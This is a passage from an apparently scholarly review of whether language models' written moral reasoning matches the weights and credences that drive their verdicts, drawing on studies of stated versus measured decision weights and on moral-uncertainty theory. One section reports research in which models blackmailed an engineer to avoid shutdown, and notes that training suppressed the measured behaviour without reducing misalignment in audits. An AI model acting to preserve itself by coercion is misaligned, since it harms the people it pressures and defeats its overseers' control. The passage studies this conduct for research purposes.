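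The evidence that ratings have this effect is mixed. Models that companies had trained on ratings used a richer moral vocabulary than a model specialised for coding, which Kasat and colleagues assume had less training of this kind. They also state that the coding model had a lower average stage than comparable general models, but in their results it scored 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size from the same family, scored 5.00. Overall, the type of training had no significant effect on the stage.

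Reasoning models also receive rewards for correct final answers, whatever their traces say. In the basic method, training adjusts the model's parameters in the direction

∇E[R] = E[ R(ŷ) · (∇ log M(c | x) + ∇ log M(ŷ | x, c)) ]

Here R(ŷ) is the reward for the verdict ŷ, and ∇ is the change in parameters that most increases the quantity after it. The first term in the inner brackets makes the whole trace c more likely when a rewarded verdict follows it, including any theory in the trace that had no influence. But a theory that makes no difference to the verdict will appear before rewarded and unrewarded verdicts alike. The updates that affect it cancel out on average, so training makes the model neither more nor less likely to name it. The model can therefore keep a habit of naming theories that it learned from human essays.

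When a trace does help the model reach rewarded answers, the same method strengthens the trace. Cox and colleagues used this to explain why a reasoning model's answers seemed to depend more on its trace. But contested dilemmas usually have no correct answer to reward, so the effect may be small for them.

### Training on the reasons for good conduct

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that teaching a model moral explanations can change how it acts, which suggests the explanations are more than decoration. They studied fictional dilemmas in which models sometimes misbehaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. According to Clauday's summary of the work, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses that included ethical deliberation cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, while training on the same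 responses without the deliberation cut it only to 15%.

The effect also extended beyond situations like those in training. The researchers trained a model on three million tokens of conversations in which an AI advises users about their ethical dilemmas. Clauday reports that this improved the model's own conduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test did. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that training on the test-like examples also suppressed the measured behaviour without reducing misalignment in separate audits.

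These results are strong evidence that training on written reasons can shape a model's conduct, but weaker evidence that the reasons it later writes drive what it does. The model may have learned to deliberate and act on the result. Or the explanations in its training may have given it a general aversion to coercion, which prevents blackmail without relying on what the model writes about dignity and consent. Researchers could compare the trained model's behaviour with and without a reasoning trace. If it still refused to blackmail anyone without one, written deliberation would not be necessary for the refusal.

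It is also unclear how far the effects of such training carry over to other kinds of cases. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results for a different method, which adds documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through a model's training. The bad examples made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. In more realistic tests, models trained on good examples scored about the same as models trained on bad ones. Training that makes an ethical theory determine a model's verdicts in one kind of case may therefore fail to do so in another, even if the model's explanations sound equally principled in both.

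## Stated weights compared with weights measured from choices

Researchers can check a stated weight, such as "the duty weighs more", by estimating the model's decision weights from many of its choices and comparing them with what it wrote. This doesn't require altering the reasoning trace or reading the model's activations. The most careful such experiments use non-moral choices, such as which of two drugs is better, while studies of moral choices use coarser measures.

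### How to estimate a decision weight

A single verdict doesn't show how much weight a model gives each feature of a case. If a model recommends keeping a promise instead of helping a stranger, it may have given the promise a lot of weight or the help very little. Researchers therefore write many cases and vary the features independently so they can separate the features' effects. For example, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 self-driving-car dilemmas that varied nine features, including the number of victims, their ages and whether they were crossing legally.

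The usual way to analyse the choices is to fit a formula in which the log-odds of choosing option A is a weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the model chooses A, and each d is the amount by which A exceeds B on one feature. β₀ is any tendency to choose A regardless of content, for instance because A comes first, and each of the other βs is the decision weight of one feature. Researchers find the β values that best fit the recorded choices and check whether the formula predicts choices in new cases.

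Suppose a model writes that keeping a promise counts twice as much as a modest benefit to a stranger (the numbers in this example are invented). A researcher gives it three kinds of case many times, randomizing the order of the options so that β₀ is zero.

| Difference between the options | Model chooses A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps a promise, and the benefits are equal | 73% | 1 |
| A brings the modest benefit, and no promise is at stake | 88% | 2 |
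| A keeps a promise, and B brings the modest benefit | 27% | −1 |

The promise has a weight of 1, measured from the cases without a difference in benefit, and the benefit has a weight of 2, measured from the cases without a promise. The benefit therefore counts twice as much as the promise, whereas the model wrote that the promise counts twice as much as the benefit. The conflict cases can be used to check the formula, which predicts that the model will keep the promise in 27% of them (log-odds of 1 − 2 = −1). If the weights had been 2 for the promise and 1 for the benefit, the model would have kept the promise in 73% of conflicts.

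Only the ratio of the measured weights can be compared with the weights a model states, because a model that chooses more consistently has larger measured weights on every factor. The ratio also depends on the size of the benefit, so if a model says a promise counts twice as much as "a benefit" without saying how large the benefit is, these numbers can't refute the claim.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general measure of faithfulness. It compares the causal effect of each concept in a question with the effect that the model's explanations imply, based on how often they cite the concept as a cause.

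### Named reasons and measured drivers

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reason a model names with the reason inferred from its choices. They tested four small models, each with and without thinking, on choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Every option was low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted the formula to choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones. They showed every problem in four layouts and sampled three answers to each.

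The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. The attribute that the model named matched the main driver identified by the formula in only 61.0% of cases. Still, the models did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the replacement less than 1% of the time.

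The 61.0% figure partly reflects errors in the formula. In the 19.6% of cases where the formula predicted the wrong option, its "driver" was an attribute that favoured the option the model had rejected. A model that gave a reason for its actual choice could not match it. If all of those cases counted as mismatches, they would make up half of all mismatches, and the model would have named the driver in about 76% of the remaining cases. However, some matches were easy. If all combinations of levels were equally likely, each option would be better on exactly one attribute in 24% of the problems, leaving only one sensible reason for either choice.

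Many of the mismatches also occurred where the two strongest attributes had similar influence. The attribute the model named differed from the one that drove its actual choice in 42.0% of the cases where the top two were closest in influence, compared with 11.0% of those where one was clearly ahead.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the problems. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named as most important differed from the fitted driver, and deleted the information about one or the other. Deleting the fitted driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and deleting the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Some of these choices would have changed without any deletion, since two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time across layouts and samples. The named attribute may therefore have had little influence in these cases.

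Thinking raised the rate of matches in three of the four model families. For example, GPT-5-mini's rate on software rose from 61.7% to 77.2%. The rate fell in the Ministral family, but the formula also predicted that family's choices less well, so the lower rate may be due more to the formula than to the reasons.

### Models trained to hold known weights

Freedman and Toni had to infer the weights from choices that the models already made. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead assigned weights to the models. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. They gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

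The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then recorded 50 new choices for each and used the log-odds formula to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. These conversations did not include the models' earlier choices, so the models could not infer their answers from them.

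The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from choices. The untrained weights are those the models applied to 100 kinds of choice that did not appear in training.

| Weights that the model reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained weights, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained weights | 0.46 | 0.40 |
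| Untrained weights, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Without the training on choices, the models could not predict the random weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so general knowledge of what people like doesn't explain the trained models' accuracy. To give the models practice at reporting weights, the researchers trained them on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The improvement carried over to new kinds of choice and to weights that the researchers had not instilled. The resulting correlations are close to 0.80, the highest found in people.

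These results show that a model's description of its own weights can be informative. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the measured weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29), and even that figure comes from averages of ten reports. Practice may have improved the reports partly by teaching the models how to use the numerical scale.

A model can accurately report its weights without observing its own decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that training on choices could have given the model a stored fact about its preferences that it later retrieves. Plunkett and colleagues also leave this possibility open. A retrieved fact would be as useful as an observed one for predicting the model's next hundred verdicts, but it would not reveal that something unusual, such as a remark by the user, had driven the current verdict.

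Results from a different training method suggest that models can learn more than the wording of good explanations. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to explain which features of a prompt had influenced them. The training explanations were based on how earlier versions of the models responded to altered prompts. The trained models' explanations often described their current behaviour more accurately than they described the behaviour of those earlier versions.

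None of these experiments trained or tested moral weights. A model that can report how much weight Macbeth gives to ceilings may be worse at reporting how much weight it gives to promises, because its training data also includes a lot of text about how much promises should count.

### General principles and particular cases

For moral choices, researchers have mostly compared what a model says about a principle in general with what it chooses in particular cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions on subjects such as moral dilemmas, financial risk and fairness, and several concrete scenarios for each. They put each general question in ten wordings. Their measure of deviation is

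D = |Pr(principle | scenarios) − Pr(principle)|

A model that endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in half of the scenarios has a deviation of |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the moral dilemmas, it was 0.241 for GPT-4.1 and 0.423 for Gemini. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, although it chose in concrete scenarios.

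A model can deviate in this way without its weights changing. GPT-4.1 answered that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. When swerving would kill two people, it chose not to swerve. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a shift from utilitarianism to deontology, but the same weights could produce both choices. If each life saved counts 1 and each death caused by swerving counts −3, swerving scores 5 − 3 = 2 in the first scenario and 5 − 6 = −1 in the second. Both choices also fit the general answer, which concerned only one death. The choices do show that GPT-4.1 was not weighing every life equally, since a utilitarian who did so would swerve in both scenarios.

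The general question and the concrete case can also be about different things. When asked whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success in choosing a partner, GPT-4.1 answered yes. It then chose the more attractive partner when it played a man called Peter, and the richer one when it played a woman called Kate. Its "yes" was a claim about how people behave, so the choice for Kate doesn't contradict a stated preference. The change from Peter to Kate still suggests that gender influenced the choice without appearing in the stated reasoning, because GPT-4.1 justified Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned her gender.

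Forcing a model to answer a general question can also create a mismatch between its stated weights and those measured from its choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values matters more, for every pair of 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. They compared the resulting rankings with those based on the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to pick one value from each pair. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer that the values were equal or that it depends, because the ranking then used only its definite answers. Many of the priorities Llama stated when forced to choose were an effect of the question format, so the low correlation alone doesn't show that it fails to act on its priorities.

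When the models could decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlations fell to about zero or below, because many models rarely chose and the remaining choices gave no stable ranking. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking in its instructions for the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the choices closer to the ranking, and in the Claude models it moved them further away. A model may therefore choose on some other basis even when its instructions include its stated ranking.

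### A judgement that carries little weight in the decision

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, studied a case in which models make a moral judgement and then decline to act on it. Two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. The researchers tested 12 models in 19 configurations, since some ran both with and without thinking. In a related set of scenarios, models rated such patients' responsibility for their behaviour at 4.43 on a five-point scale, and people rated it at 4.42. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the history, while the models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of trials.

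The responsibility rating is not a statement about who should get the kidney, so it is not a large stated weight that conflicts with the small decision weight. When the researchers asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of the patient's behaviour, the models' average rating was 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. The models' stated view that behaviour should count for little therefore matched their choices. Hosseini and colleagues describe the models as consistent, with a different view of fairness from most people.

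The models' choices did depend somewhat on responsibility, however. They gave the kidney to the patient without the history in 24.2% of trials when the other patient had known the risks, and in 7.5% when that patient could not have known. A strict rule that past behaviour never counts would have produced no difference. These figures are averages over 19 configurations, so they don't show whether the models that responded to this detail were the ones that considered it fair to do so.

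The researchers also examined the written reasoning of five configurations in 450 trials. In 279 trials the model rated the patient as highly responsible and still chose at random, and in 97% of these it acknowledged the responsibility in writing and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. This is only weak evidence that a concern for fairness produced the choice, since almost any defence of a random draw will mention fairness. The researchers also labelled the reasoning by keyword search, and two configurations supplied only an explanation written for the reader.

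An earlier study also supports the fairness explanation. Hosseini and colleagues report that models rarely chose a coin flip when the patients differed in age, number of dependants or general health. If the models chose coin flips simply to avoid hard choices, they would probably have done so in these cases too.

Earlier questions and scenarios in the conversation also affected the decision. When models made the allocation in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Statements and choices from the same conversation can influence each other, so their agreement may overstate how consistent a model is from one user to the next.

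### When no fixed weights fit the choices

Comparing stated weights with measured ones assumes that there are weights to measure. If each option had a fixed score, a model that judged X worse than Y and Y worse than Z would also judge X worse than Z. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this with five models that answered without reasoning first. The models chose the worse of two wrongs that violated different values, such as loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

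The model's more frequent choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets and no ranking in the other 24. Reversing the order within the pairs changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

Fixed weights could still explain some of these failures. If three wrongs are about equally bad and a model leans towards whichever comes first, it can judge X worse than Y, Y worse than Z and Z worse than X. The β₀ term in the log-odds formula is there to account for this leaning. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the choices over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, but it matched none of the individual sets of choices. They call the averaged ranking an artefact. That seems too strong for averaging over orders, which cancels a leaning towards the first option, but it is a fair warning about averaging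 over severity. A small betrayal and a large one may belong in different places in the ranking, in which case a single weight for loyalty would not describe either accurately.

Weights can also depend on other features of the case. If a model gives full weight to promises made freely and none to promises made under threat, a researcher who doesn't record the threats will find an intermediate weight that fits neither kind, and might conclude that the model's accurate account of its rule is false. Adding a term such as β₁₂d₁d₂ solves this by letting the weight of one feature depend on another. Such terms were unnecessary in Freedman and Toni's tasks, where treating every combination of attributes separately predicted 80.6% of choices, compared with 80.4% for the simple sum. Moral considerations may well interact more than software attributes do, so a study of moral weights would need to run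 the same check.

### The reversal test

A researcher can test a particular moral weighing without estimating every weight. The researcher uses the model's stated reasoning to predict which change to the case should reverse the verdict, then makes that change and sees whether the verdict reverses. This result can be observed directly, whereas asking a model whether a factor mattered can produce denials that are hard to check, as happened in the experiments with cues.

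One model wrote that a promise counts twice as much as a modest benefit to a stranger. If benefits to different strangers add up, the model should favour keeping the promise when breaking it would help one stranger, be undecided at two and favour breaking it at three. With weights of 2 and 1, it would keep the promise in 73%, 50% and 27% of samples respectively. With the weights estimated from its choices, it would keep the promise in only 27% of samples when breaking it would help one stranger. Researchers should also check that the verdict stays the same after an irrelevant change, such as renaming the stranger.

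Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, gives an example of verdicts that mostly reverse where a known weight predicts. Ji built small text models, much simpler than a language model, that score an activity by the number of people it helps, plus a bonus if somebody has promised it. After Ji set the bonus to 2.5, the models should have kept a promise when the alternative helped one or two more people and broken it when the alternative helped at least three more. They kept it in 91.7% of the first set of cases and broke it in 100% of the second. In similar cases with a more formal pledge, some verdicts failed to reverse because the model had misread the number of people. A failed reversal can therefore result from misunderstanding the case as well as from a false account of the weights.

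The right change to the case depends on the kind of reason in the text. If the reason is that the promise is binding whatever the benefit, the verdict should hold however many strangers would benefit, but reverse if the person who received the promise waives it. If the reason is only that the duty "weighs more", the verdict should reverse when the duty disappears, but the text doesn't specify how large a benefit would outweigh the duty, so the researcher has to ask the model for a threshold.

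Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked for such changes on non-moral tasks. In one task, seven models predicted whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. The researchers then asked each model to alter the details so that its prediction would reverse, and tried the altered version in a new conversation. The prediction reversed in 97% of cases. But across the tasks, the models usually made far larger changes than necessary. In another task, when o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house 46% of the time. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, their income predictions reversed in only 36% of cases, mostly because the changes were too small.

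A model that chooses which change to the case would reverse its verdict can therefore pass by choosing an easy one. For example, it might answer that it would recommend selling the COVID tests if every household were rich and the better tests would save a billion lives. Almost any set of weights would reverse the verdict there, so we would learn little about the weight the model gives to the duty to the poorest. Adding vouchers for poor households would be a more informative test, because the benefits of selling would stay the same.

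## From written weighing to credences in moral theories

Decision weights show how much each consideration moves a model's verdicts. A reader who comes across "the duty weighs more" may want to know something further, namely how strongly the model believes in deontology. The question has practical importance because some researchers want AI systems to choose actions by weighing several moral theories according to their credibility. To read a credence off a model's text, one has to assume four things:

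1. The considerations in the text moved the verdict.
2. Each of those considerations belongs to a particular moral theory.
3. Considerations that are more prominent in the text have larger decision weights.
4. The decision weights reveal the model's credence in each theory.

Any of these assumptions can fail while the other three hold. A useful starting point is a case in which credences do produce the verdict.

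### Expected choiceworthiness

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord give an influential account of how to act when unsure which moral theory is true in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours or opposes it. Their rule is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is its average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by credence:

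EC(a) = c(T₁) · V₁(a) + c(T₂) · V₂(a) + …

Here c(T₁) is the credence in the first theory and V₁(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on that theory. They defend the rule by comparing moral uncertainty with other kinds. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1000th digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7, even though the digit is a fixed mathematical fact. They see no reason to treat uncertainty about moral truths differently.

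Suppose a user asks a model whether to tell a lie that would spare a friend a serious loss. The lie is worth +10 on consequentialism and −20 on deontology, and telling the truth is worth 0 on both. With a credence of 0.6 in consequentialism and 0.4 in deontology, the lie scores

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

The model should recommend the truth, even though it assigns consequentialism the higher credence. With a credence of p in consequentialism, the lie scores 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20, which is positive only if p is above 2/3.

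Even if a reader knew that the model followed this rule and used these values, a single verdict would only set a limit on its credence in consequentialism. A recommendation to tell the truth, for example, would show that the credence was no higher than 2/3.

### If something else moved the verdict

Suppose the model's credence in consequentialism is 0.75, so the lie scores +2.5 and the model would normally recommend it. The user adds that they hope the answer is honesty. This lowers the lie's score by 5, to −2.5, and the model recommends telling the truth. Its reasoning mentions the friend's loss and the duty not to deceive, but not the user's hope. The reader wrongly concludes that the credence is at most 2/3. A reader who recovered the score of −2.5 from repeated verdicts would solve 30p − 20 = −2.5 and get a credence of 0.58.

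The error here is one of omission. All the reasons in the text may have counted, but the text leaves out the cue, so the reader attributes the cue's effect to the theories. The size and direction of the error depend on the cue, so a researcher who knows about the cue can correct the error by removing the cue and asking again. Adding the opposite cue and averaging the results would be less reliable, because Blandfort and colleagues found that matched cues often have unequal effects.

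Written reasoning that doesn't affect the verdict leads to a different error. Suppose training has given the model a habit of recommending honesty, and it then writes about duties because most essays on lying do. The text might happen to describe the model's grounds correctly, but if it doesn't, the reader mistakes how the model tends to write about lying for its moral beliefs. Collecting more answers would not correct this error, because it would only measure how the model writes more precisely.

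A cue can also slant a trace that does drive the verdict. Suppose the friend's loss prevails in 70% of the model's traces without the user's remark and in 30% with it, and the verdict follows the trace. Each trace then accurately reflects what drives its verdict, but the reader mistakes the balance of arguments for a stable feature of the model. Sampling new traces from a prompt without the remark would expose this error, but altering the trace would not, because the verdict does depend on the trace.

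### Which theory a reason belongs to

Assigning a model's stated reasons to moral theories is difficult even when those reasons drove its verdict. In the list of rationales that Samway and colleagues used for their self-driving-car dilemmas, saving the weaker person so that everyone has a better chance of surviving counts as consequentialist, while saving the more vulnerable person counts as deontological. A model that writes "the child is less likely to survive the impact, so the car should spare the child" could receive either label.

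In one of their published examples, a model must save either two criminals or two women. It takes what it calls a utilitarian perspective, finds no reason to prefer either group because they are the same size, and picks the first. The classifier labeled this reasoning as equal treatment and random choice, both of which count as deontological. But a utilitarian who counts only lives would also have no preference between groups of equal size and could choose at random. Such labels could partly explain the researchers' finding that models sound more deontological when the groups are equal in size.

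Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some rationales could be either consequentialist or deontological, and that what they call consequentialism is mostly act utilitarianism. Rule utilitarianism judges acts by whether they conform to rules that promote well-being when people follow them. If the model advises against the lie because people need to be able to trust one another, its rationale could be rule utilitarian or deontological.

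### Turning prominence into a percentage

Someone who wanted a credence from these labels could start with CDGAP, the share of consequentialist rationales minus the share of deontological ones. If every rationale belongs to one of the two theories, the two shares add up to 1, so

consequentialist share = (1 + CDGAP) / 2

The table applies this to the averages across models.

| Dilemmas | Reasoning before the decision | Reasoning after the decision |
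|---|---|---|
| All | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| Age | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| Gender | 42.9% | 49.9% |
| Social status | 47.9% | 55.2% |
| Fitness | 51.4% | 62.2% |

If these percentages were credences, models would believe in consequentialism more when they explained their choices afterwards, yet that is when they saved the larger group less often. This doesn't prove that the reasons conflict with the choices, because CDGAP comes from all 640 dilemmas and UTILITY only from those with unequal groups. But it doesn't support treating the percentages as the beliefs behind the choices.

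The differences between rows are harder to reconcile with credences. Consequentialism is a general theory, and a person's degree of belief in it shouldn't fall from 68% to 43% because the next dilemma concerns gender instead of age. Samway and colleagues suggest that people often discuss age in terms of life expectancy and gender in terms of fairness, and that models do the same. If so, the percentages partly measure which arguments usually accompany a topic.

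They also depend on how researchers measure prominence. Suppose a trace contains one consequentialist rationale, which the classifier ranks as most relevant, followed by two deontological ones. If successive rationales get weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the consequentialist share is 55%. If all three count equally, it is 33%. Neither method is obviously a better guide to decision weights, since a writer may state the decisive consideration in one line because nobody would dispute it, then spend three paragraphs on a minor one.

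### Separating credence from stakes

Even a perfect measurement of decision weights would not determine a model's credences, because expected choiceworthiness multiplies each credence by what is at stake on that theory. In the lie example, consequentialism contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6 in favour of the lie and deontology contributes 0.4 × 20 = 8 against it. Another model might have credences of 0.75 in consequentialism and 0.25 in deontology, and rate the lie at +8 and −32 on those theories. The contributions are again 6 and 8, so both models recommend telling the truth.

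Testing more cases doesn't distinguish the two models. Doubling the friend's loss turns 10 into 20 for one model and 8 into 16 for the other, and the contribution is 12 for both. In general, multiplying the credence odds by any factor and dividing the relative stakes by the same factor leaves every choice unchanged.

Some philosophers deny that there is any fact about how the stakes on one theory compare with those on another. *Moral Uncertainty* argues that such comparisons often make sense, and that there is a principled way to put theories on a common scale when they don't. But a reader of the model's text needs to know how the model actually compares the stakes, and an account of how one ought to compare them doesn't show that, even if it is right.

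A researcher could try to fix the stakes by writing them into the prompt. If the lie's value on deontology stays at −20, a model with credences of 0.6 in consequentialism and 0.4 in deontology should switch to recommending the lie once its value on consequentialism exceeds 13.3. A model with credences of 0.75 and 0.25 should switch at 6.7. This would work only if the model accepted the numbers and applied its own credences to them, but it could easily treat the question as an arithmetic exercise and make up credences to complete it.

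Moral doubt can also look like factual doubt. If the model thinks the lie has only an even chance of working, the lie's expected value under consequentialism falls from 10 to 5. The model then gives less weight to the benefit without believing any less in consequentialism. *Moral Uncertainty* describes someone deciding whether to eat chicken who is unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. Someone reading a model's text may also be unable to tell which kind of doubt it expresses.

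The inference also depends on which rule the model follows, if it follows any. Under the rule called My Favorite Theory, an agent acts on the theory it has the most credence in. With a credence of 0.6 in consequentialism and 0.4 in the rival theory, this rule favours the lie, while maximizing expected choiceworthiness favours the truth. If the model recommended telling the truth, its credence in consequentialism would be at most 1/2 under My Favorite Theory and at most 2/3 under maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

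MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject My Favorite Theory partly because its advice depends on how one counts theories. Under this view, someone with 40% credence in a non-consequentialist theory and 60% in utilitarianism should follow utilitarianism. If they then learn that utilitarianism has two versions and give each 30%, the non-consequentialist theory becomes the favourite, although nothing important has changed. Looking for the leading theory in a model's text raises the same problem, because splitting a family of theories into more labels can take away its lead.

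A further difficulty is that a model might hedge between moral theories and recommend something that neither supports, so its verdict couldn't be attributed to either one alone. In another of their cases, Susan gives equal credence to the views that chimpanzees' welfare matters significantly and that it doesn't matter. One option is permissible on the first view and extremely wrong on the second, another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong on both. They think Susan should take the third, even though she is certain that it is wrong. The compromise that Qwen3-30B proposed for the COVID tests could be a hedge of this kind, or the model may have learned that people like compromises.

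### Accounts of what a credence is

Whether unfaithful text matters to a model's credences depends on what credences are. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean literally that the models have mental states that help to cause behaviour. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt the three usual ways of measuring credences: asking the model how confident it is, seeing how often it gives the same answer, and reading the probabilities of tokens such as "Yes".

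One of Keeling and Street's worries concerns temperature, a setting that makes a model's sampling more or less random. Imagine a model that can only answer yes or no to "Is consequentialism true?" and answers yes in 73% of samples at the usual setting of 1. It would answer yes in 88% of samples at 0.5 and in 62% at 2, but it is implausible that changing the setting changes the model's beliefs. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, normally 1, but say that this would still not explain why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. Token probabilities are no easier to interpret, because there is no obvious way to combine, for example, a 70% probability for "Yes" and a 12% probability for "probably" into one degree of belief. Written moral reasoning comes from the same sampling process, so the share of reasoning traces that favour a theory also depends on the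 temperature.

Many philosophers think that a belief is an inner representation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a "thought log" that would list a system's beliefs, goals and credences as they change. An entry for a chess program might give a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. Chalmers objects to using reasoning traces as such a log because they are often inaccurate and probably leave out important attitudes. On this account, an unfaithful text misreports a state that may still exist, and the remedy is to look for that state inside the model.

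It is unclear which internal states would represent a model's credences in moral theories. Researchers usually train probes on statements they know to be true or false, but there is no agreement on which moral theories are true. Chalmers describes two principles for deciding what an internal state represents. One relies on what the state correlates with, and works less well for abstract concepts. It is especially hard to apply to consequentialism, because whether consequentialism is true doesn't change, so no state could vary with its truth. The other principle relies on what the state does. But a state that raised the model's credence in consequentialism would push its choices in the same direction as one that raised the stakes under consequentialism.

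On a behaviourist account, which is common in economics, a credence is part of the best mathematical description of somebody's choices. Keeling and Street explain Leonard Savage's theorem that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways can be described as maximizing expected utility with a unique set of credences. On this account, what the model writes is irrelevant to what its credences are. The text might help a reader guess them, but the guess would be unreliable if the text were unfaithful.

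This account is also hard to apply to moral theories. Wasson and colleagues found that many of the sets of moral choices models made fit no single ranking, so those choices may not be consistent enough for the theorem to apply. In addition, Savage's credences are unique only if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which possibility is true. Under moral uncertainty, the possibilities are moral theories, so an outcome's value does depend on which one is true.

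Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires wherever doing so explains behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives the example of someone buying a coffee. Saying that the person wanted coffee and believed that buying one was the way to get it is much simpler than explaining the purchase through cell biology, and loses little accuracy. Explaining an apple's fall doesn't require beliefs or desires, because gravity is just as simple an explanation and predicts more.

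A model's writing is part of its behaviour, so unfaithful text matters more on this account than on the other two. If a model's essays suggest a credence of 0.8 in deontology and its choices suggest 0.3, no single number explains both well. An interpreter can dismiss small mismatches as noise, but large and regular ones give reason to doubt that the model has a definite credence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model that only converses has no clear boundary between acting and speaking, so it may be impossible to tell which of two conflicting statements shows its real belief. We can at least assume that animals want food and safety, but we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, much as we are unsure of both the stakes and the credences in the lie example.

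*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents have beliefs and desires according to the viable interpretationist theories and those that treat belief as a disposition to behave in certain ways. But a system can have beliefs about many things without having a credence in consequentialism, just as many people have firm moral opinions and have never considered the theory.

### Worthless, noisy, formative or empty

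The best argument for dismissing written weighing entirely as evidence of credences is that a model may write much the same essay whatever it believes. Suppose it stresses duty in 80% of its answers about lying if its credence in deontology is high, and in 78% if it is low. A reader who thought high and low credence equally likely, and then read an answer that stressed duty, should raise the chance of high credence only from 50% to 80/(80 + 78), or 50.6%. The true figures could well be this close, because models learn from essays that routinely present both sides.

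But nobody has measured them, and models' descriptions of themselves are sometimes informative. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could report, with some accuracy, how heavily they weighed different factors in choices such as which condo to buy. This doesn't show that models' moral essays reflect what drives their verdicts, but it does show that we can't dismiss everything a model writes about its own weighing without testing it.

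A more optimistic view is that the text is noisy evidence that researchers can calibrate. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best support, although its tasks were not moral. Nine models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case, the researchers used 16 separate prompts, some requesting a probability and others a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at given odds. They then checked whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the answers.

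For the most capable models, predictions from the inferred belief put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did worse, and they often applied different thresholds to mathematically equivalent decisions. For example, they tended to need a higher probability before acting when the researchers presented the decision as a bet.

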